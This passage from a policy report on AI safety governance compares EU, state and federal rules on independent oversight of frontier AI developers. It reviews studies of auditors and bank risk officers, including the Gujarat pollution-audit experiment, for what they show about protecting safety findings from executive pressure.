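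The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to describe in their safety frameworks how they divide responsibility for severe risks. It separates four roles. A board committee or another independent body oversees the work, and the executives who run research and products own the risks they create. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. Someone else, such as a chief audit executive, assures the board that the whole process is adequate. Gomez and colleagues note that companies can decide who provides this assurance, as long as the results reach the board or an equivalent body.

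The rule on monitoring is the most demanding. A company can be presumed to have complied only if the executive in charge of monitoring does not also run research or product development. Since July 2026 OpenAI's safety teams have reported to Mia Glaese, whose post covers both research and safety. If Glaese has the monitoring role, OpenAI would find it hard to claim the presumption, though it could name a different executive or show that it meets the commitment in another way.

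The code also comes closer than SB 53 to requiring someone to act. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must decide whether the model's risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. But the signatory writes and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk, which weakens the requirement.

Both sets of rules make it harder to change a framework quietly. Signatories to the code must record how and why they changed their framework. SB 53 requires a company to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, so a company could lower a standard, launch a model and explain the change three weeks later.

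The experts who chaired the chapter's drafting warned that Europe's protections for AI whistleblowers had gaps. They urged the EU's AI Office to open a dedicated reporting channel, which it did in November 2025.

### Illinois and New York

Illinois was the first American state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028. A California State Assembly analysis describes a draft of that state's SB 53 that required annual audits from 2030, which would have given the new auditing profession time to grow, but the final law left out the audit requirement.

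The Illinois auditors will check each year whether a developer follows its own published protocols, according to the law firm Akerman. This would address a recurring problem in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, where outsiders could read the framework but not check how the company applied it. But a developer that promises very little will pass easily, and a yearly audit may come long after a launch.

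According to *Illinois SB 315*, a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, the results go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and the public gets a summary. These recipients do not depend on the company for their jobs, unlike the executives who receive most internal findings. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that Illinois also has stronger duties on internal whistleblower reporting than the other two states.

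New York's RAISE Act adds less. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. These incident reports come too late to pass on a tester's warning before launch. Akerman also found that neither California nor New York yet had a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own plan.

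### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Sarbanes-Oxley imposed roughly this arrangement on listed companies after WorldCom, with an outside auditor reporting to a committee of directors.

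The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force, so nobody can use it to make a committee hear a finding or to penalise directors who ignore one. It may still have some indirect effect. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on what the company told the public about its safety practices, so a company that advertised its commitments under the accord and then neglected them could face similar claims.

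### Bills before Congress

No federal law specifically protects AI employees who report safety risks. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, with support from both parties. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that he tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

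The bill would protect more people than SB 53 does, because it includes independent contractors and former employees. It would also cover more dangers, since employees could report a company's failure to respond properly to a specific threat to public safety even if the company had broken no law. That would address the main legal complaint in the open letter. Sayidali and colleagues support a federal law but want Congress to expand the current proposals.

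The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require independent organisations to review the largest developers. It would also allow the commerce secretary to suspend a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). None of the rules in the table gives a named official such a direct power to stop development.

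A federal bill could weaken some existing protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois "would be federalized", according to the office of one of the bill's sponsors. If Congress replaced California's SB 53 without passing the whistleblower bill or something like it, employees in the state could lose their right to an anonymous channel and the quarterly report to directors.

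Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as eager to investigate AI companies but undecided about how to organise the work. Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

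## What studies of auditors and risk officers have measured

Most of the laws and proposals for protecting safety findings assume that people report more honestly when the launch executive doesn't hire them, pay them or control who hears their findings. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption on pollution auditors, internal auditors and bank risk officers. None of the studies described here took place at an AI company, and their results don't all agree.

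The studies also differ in how well they can show cause and effect. If researchers randomly choose which companies get a new arrangement, the companies with and without it should be alike on average in everything else, so a later difference between them is probably an effect of the arrangement. If companies choose for themselves, the difference may come from whatever led some of them to adopt it.

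### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, in western India, ordered the state's most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit each plant in three seasons, measure its emissions and send a report to the state regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The court added safeguards, some of them strict. An audit firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley requires only the lead partner to rotate off after five. The regulator can also strike off an auditor who files inaccurate reports.

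These safeguards did not work well. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but properly taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, agreed to by the regulator, on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. A lottery put about half of the plants under new rules, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant under the new rules and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the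 most accurate half of the auditors, judged against the engineers' readings, earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers repeated readings at a sample of plants in both groups, so the researchers could compare what auditors reported with what was probably true. In the table, "just below the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit.

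| Measure | Plants that hired their own auditors | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for soot and dust just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings for soot and dust just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but some auditors still misreported their readings. Those who made up a number seem to have preferred one just under the limit, perhaps because a very low reading would have looked suspicious. If AI companies published enough test results, an outsider could look for the same pattern in them. Finding it would not prove misreporting, since a developer might honestly improve its safeguards until they just pass. Duflo and colleagues could rule out the equivalent explanation in Gujarat only because the engineers had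 repeated the readings.

Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. So the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors. The IIA distinguishes between an auditor's position and state of mind. The experiment changed the auditors' position, and their reports changed with it, although their characters presumably did not.

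About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also had average pollution 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the usual spread in readings) lower than the comparison group. That estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

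Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate findings changed behaviour only where someone was likely to act on them, which is a reason to worry about the many AI rules that name a recipient for a finding but don't require a response.

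### Why the experiment can't isolate one change

Each plant in the reformed group had a randomly assigned auditor. The auditors were paid from a central fund, their measurements were repeated, and from the second year they could earn bonuses for accuracy. The study had too few plants to test these changes separately, so it shows that the package worked but not how much each part contributed.

The pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants jumped when the bonuses began at the start of the second year, which suggests that paying for accuracy helped. But the timing of the bonuses wasn't randomized, so something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that some parts of the reform would have done little alone. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors work, even with occasional repeat measurements.

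The Gujarat experiment changed both how auditors were paid and how they were selected, so its results don't show how much it helps to remove the fee while the company still chooses the auditor. METR and Transluce work under a similar arrangement, since they take no payment from OpenAI but depend on it for their next invitation. The argument about leniency suggests that the company's choice may matter a good deal.

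Repeat measurements would be easier for AI companies to copy. If engineers check each reading with a probability of 20%, an auditor who falsifies one has an 80% chance of escaping. For five falsified readings, checked independently, the chance that the engineers repeat at least one is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

If a company ran hundreds of safety tests before a launch and had a separate team rerun a random fifth of them, the team would probably catch a habit of skewing results. It could easily miss a single altered result on which the launch depended, so tests near a capability threshold should probably have a much higher chance of being rerun.

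Gujarat also differs from an AI laboratory in that its auditors sampled the same pollutants by a standard method, against fixed numerical limits that neither they nor the plants had written. Many of the false reports were very crude, since auditors were apparently inventing data to save money. AI testers are more likely to run a real test and then argue about what it means, which a second measurement would not settle. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the engineers might begin to collude with the auditors.

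Credit-rating agencies grade the safety of debts, and their judgements are more like those in AI testing. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of a single agency, whose internal surveillance team judged complicated bundles of debt more accurately than its ratings team, which was closer to the business side. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Duflo and colleagues also cite Strobl and Xia, who compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies disagreed more when the first plausibly had more business at stake. These arrangements were not randomly assigned, but both results are consistent with the experiment.

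### Auditors who felt threatened by the audit committee

The IIA and most writers on AI governance advise that the head of an assurance function should report to directors. The evidence on internal auditors is less favourable to this advice. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, tested it with 172 experienced internal auditors. The auditors assessed the risk of fraud at either a higher or a lower level, and reported to either management or the audit committee.

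Reporting to the audit committee, which is supposed to protect auditors, made them feel more personally threatened when they had to report a high risk than reporting to management did. It also led them to give lower assessments of the risk.

Norman and colleagues attribute the lower assessments to auditors feeling threatened, and conclude that the audit committee itself can endanger an auditor's independence. It is less certain why directors would seem more threatening than managers. Audit committees had gained much power under Sarbanes-Oxley a few years earlier, and a body that can approve an auditor's dismissal is frightening as well as protective. An auditor can also discuss an early suspicion with a manager and withdraw it the next day without much harm. If the auditor takes it to the directors, they may start an investigation, and the auditor will look foolish if there was no fraud.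 The auditor must then go back to work among managers who know who reported the suspicion.

A head of safety might react in the same way. In the invented example at the start of this report, the head of safety has two defensible figures, 18% and 2.7%. Telling the launch executive the higher figure would start an argument, but telling the directors might stop the launch and bring in lawyers. The head of safety might therefore take the lower figure to the board without any executive asking. This would be hard to detect, because the head of safety would have chosen the lower figure before anyone wrote a draft.

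The result probably doesn't extend to every kind of finding. An assessment of fraud risk is a matter of judgement, so an auditor can lower it a little without saying anything false. Cynthia Cooper had little room to understate her findings when she took WorldCom's audit committee ledger entries that nobody could justify. Many AI findings are somewhere between the two, because they combine a measured test result with a judgement about what it means.

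The experiment also measured only one assessment, under artificial conditions. At a real company, an auditor may know the committee's chair and may have seen how the directors treated the last person who brought bad news. A real manager may also be involved in the fraud, as Scott Sullivan was at WorldCom, and then reporting to management would be far worse. One experiment with a moderate sample can't overturn the case for a route to the board, but it is evidence against the idea that having such a route is enough to make people candid. Regular private meetings might help, because an auditor who speaks to directors every quarter can mention a doubt without causing alarm.

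Norman and colleagues also had auditors break the fraud assessment into parts, which was meant to make the overall judgement more careful. This did not bring the expected benefits, and it affected internal and external auditors differently. A more detailed form for the Capabilities Report might not help a frightened tester much either.

### How often auditors hear an order to change a finding

Larry Rittenberg, a retired accounting professor, and Patricia Miller, a partner at Deloitte, surveyed about 500 chief audit executives in North America for the IIA's research foundation. According to Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors*, 54.7% said they had been directed at least once to omit or modify an important finding. 49.0% had been ordered not to audit a high-risk area, which leaves no draft to compare with a final report. 31.5% had been ordered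 to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against somebody.

Miller and Rittenberg also interviewed 23 people at large companies, global organisations and government bodies. Miller later described a chief auditor who was threatened with losing future job opportunities for continuing an audit. Other pressures were less direct, such as cuts to the audit department's staff and budget. Rittenberg partly blamed ineffective audit committees and company lawyers who wanted to protect an executive, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2015). Richard Chambers, then the IIA's president, did not want to call such pressure commonplace but said it was "not that uncommon, either".

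The survey has several weaknesses. Chief auditors who had been through a bad dispute may have been more willing to respond. "At least once" could mean one incident in a 30-year career. Some orders to modify a finding may have been justified, because auditors make mistakes. The percentages also don't show how many auditors obeyed.

The much larger 2015 survey that Schuett used for his figures on the three lines model included a narrower question. The magazine CFO reported that 23% of respondents had been directed to suppress or significantly change a finding they believed was valid. A further 11% preferred not to answer. Rittenberg, who wrote the report, added the two figures to get a "pressure score" of 34%. That score is better read as an upper limit for these respondents, since people decline to answer for many reasons.

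Accounting Today's *Internal auditors confront ethical pressures* reported that 29% of chief audit executives had experienced pressure, compared with 20% of ordinary staff. However, 14% of staff declined to answer, compared with 5% of chiefs. If everyone who declined had experienced pressure, the figure would be 34% for both groups. Chiefs may face more pressure because they deal with executives more often, or junior auditors may be more afraid to admit it.

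The higher figure for chief auditors in the North American survey, 55% against 29%, may be due to differences in wording, country or how the researchers found their respondents. The surveys suggest that pressure isn't rare even in a profession with written standards, a recognised route to directors and decades of practice in resisting managers, so the Boeing engineers who perceived undue pressure don't seem to be an exception.

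However, the surveys measure how common pressure is, not whether a reporting line reduces it. The headline percentages combine auditors who answer to a strong committee with others who answer in practice to the finance chief. Auditors with a better reporting line might even report more pressure, because those with a weaker one may have already learned not to challenge executives, who then have no need to pressure them.

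### Banks whose risk officers had more standing

Two studies of American banks used the financial crisis of 2007–2008 as a test of risk officers' independence. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined up to 372 banks and found that banks did better during the crisis if their chief risk officer reported directly to the board of directors. The main measure of performance was the return from holding a bank's shares through the crisis.

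This is the most direct evidence here about a reporting line in real companies, and it supports the usual advice. But the banks chose their own reporting lines, so a bank's caution could explain both why it gave its risk officer access to the board and why it avoided risky mortgages.

A made-up example shows how large a false effect this can produce. Take 100 banks, half of them cautious. In a crisis, cautious banks lose 10% of their value and the others lose 30%, whoever the risk officer reports to. Suppose that 40 of the 50 cautious banks have a risk officer who reports to the board, but only 10 of the other 50 do. The average loss among banks with the better reporting line is then

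(40 × 10% + 10 × 30%) / 50 = 14%

and among the rest it is

(10 × 10% + 40 × 30%) / 50 = 26%

The gap is 12 percentage points, even though the reporting line made no difference to any bank. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as size or board composition, but caution is hard to measure.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built a yearly index of the strength of risk management at 72 large bank holding companies, which held 78% of the American banking system's assets in 2007. Four of the index's six parts concern the chief risk officer: whether the company has one, whether the post has executive rank, whether its holder is among the five best-paid executives, and how the holder's pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two concern the experience and activity of the board's risk committee. The index therefore measures the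 officer's standing and the committee's oversight, but not the reporting line that Aebi and colleagues studied.

The study measured a bank's risk by its average share-price fall on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis had falls about 11% smaller during it. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, a similar difference in the previous year's index was associated with falls 5% to 13% smaller, depending on the method.

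The 13% comes from comparing each bank with itself over time, so lasting differences in caution between banks can't explain it. But a bank that becomes more cautious may promote its risk officer and sell its riskiest assets for that same reason. Ellul and Yerramilli think that both this and a real effect of risk officers are important in practice, and that they are very difficult to tell apart. Their further statistical tests suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain the whole result.

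Some of their results suggest that a bank's character matters. Banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade than other banks of similar size. They did not strengthen it any faster either, though they presumably would have if they had learned from their losses. Banks with strong risk management seemed to have held fewer of the riskiest mortgage securities, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers took fuller account of bank size.

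The index also relies partly on assumed pay. Companies publish pay only for their top five executives, so the researchers assumed that a lower-paid risk officer earned just less than the fifth. A fall in share price is also only an indirect measure of how a bank handles findings. Neither bank study observed a risk officer giving an executive bad news or what happened next. JPMorgan's risk officers raised many breaches before its 2012 loss without stopping the trades.

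Only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, so the title alone meant little by the time of the crisis. The differences between banks in the crisis had to come from rank, pay and the board's attention. An AI company that appoints a chief risk officer should expect questions about all three. Pay is harder to interpret at an AI company, because Ellul and Yerramilli treated a risk officer's high pay as a sign of standing but left out shares and options, which may make up most of a head of safety's pay there.

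Beltratti and Stulz, and separately Erkens and colleagues, found no evidence that financial firms with better governance performed better during the crisis. If Aebi and colleagues are right, the risk officer's position may matter more than the board features that investors usually examine.

### A study that an AI company could run

AI companies could produce better evidence than any of these studies, because they already keep most of the records. Test logs, drafts and final reports usually exist in several dated versions. A researcher could sample findings and compare the first draft of each with the text that reached the person who decided on the launch. Readers who did not know which team or reporting line a document came from would score both versions for severity. They would also note whether the final version kept the main figure, whether someone had moved the finding below a threshold,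 and how many days the finding took to reach the decision-maker.

A lower score would not prove that anyone had hidden anything, because the first draft might have been wrong. Following the Gujarat experiment, a separate team would rerun a random selection of the tests, and the researcher would check whether the draft or the final report was closer to the new result. In the invented example, if a rerun of the multi-message test again showed a failure rate of about 18%, the pooled figure of 2.7% would count as a loss of accuracy, even though its arithmetic was correct.

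Reporting lines are hard to study by comparing companies, which would be the simplest method, because there are too few large AI developers and they differ in too many other ways. Comparing one company before and after a reorganisation can also mislead. OpenAI merged safety and research in the same month as the Hugging Face attack, so either event could explain any later change in how managers treated findings.

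A lottery would work better. For each finding above a certain level of severity, the company could draw lots to decide whether the directors' safety committee also received the tester's original report. Suppose that managers weaken 40% of findings without good reason under the ordinary arrangement and 20% when the committee has a copy. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level of significance, the study would need about

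(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.2² ≈ 79

findings in each group, or about 160 in all. Findings from the same launch tend to share the same fate, so the real number would be higher, and it might take several companies or a few years to collect them. Managers might also become more careful with every finding once they knew that the directors could see some of the originals. That would be good for safety, but it would make the effect look smaller than it was.

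Secrecy need not prevent such a study, because an embedded assessor could score the documents on the company's premises and publish only the counts. A harder problem is that testers might soften their first drafts if they knew the directors could read them, as the internal auditors did in the experiment by Norman and colleagues. Comparing drafts with final reports would miss this, and might show a large improvement when the softening had only moved to an earlier stage. The researcher would therefore also have to compare the first draft with the raw test logs, and the company would have to preserve those logs before anyone knew which findings the lottery would send to the board.
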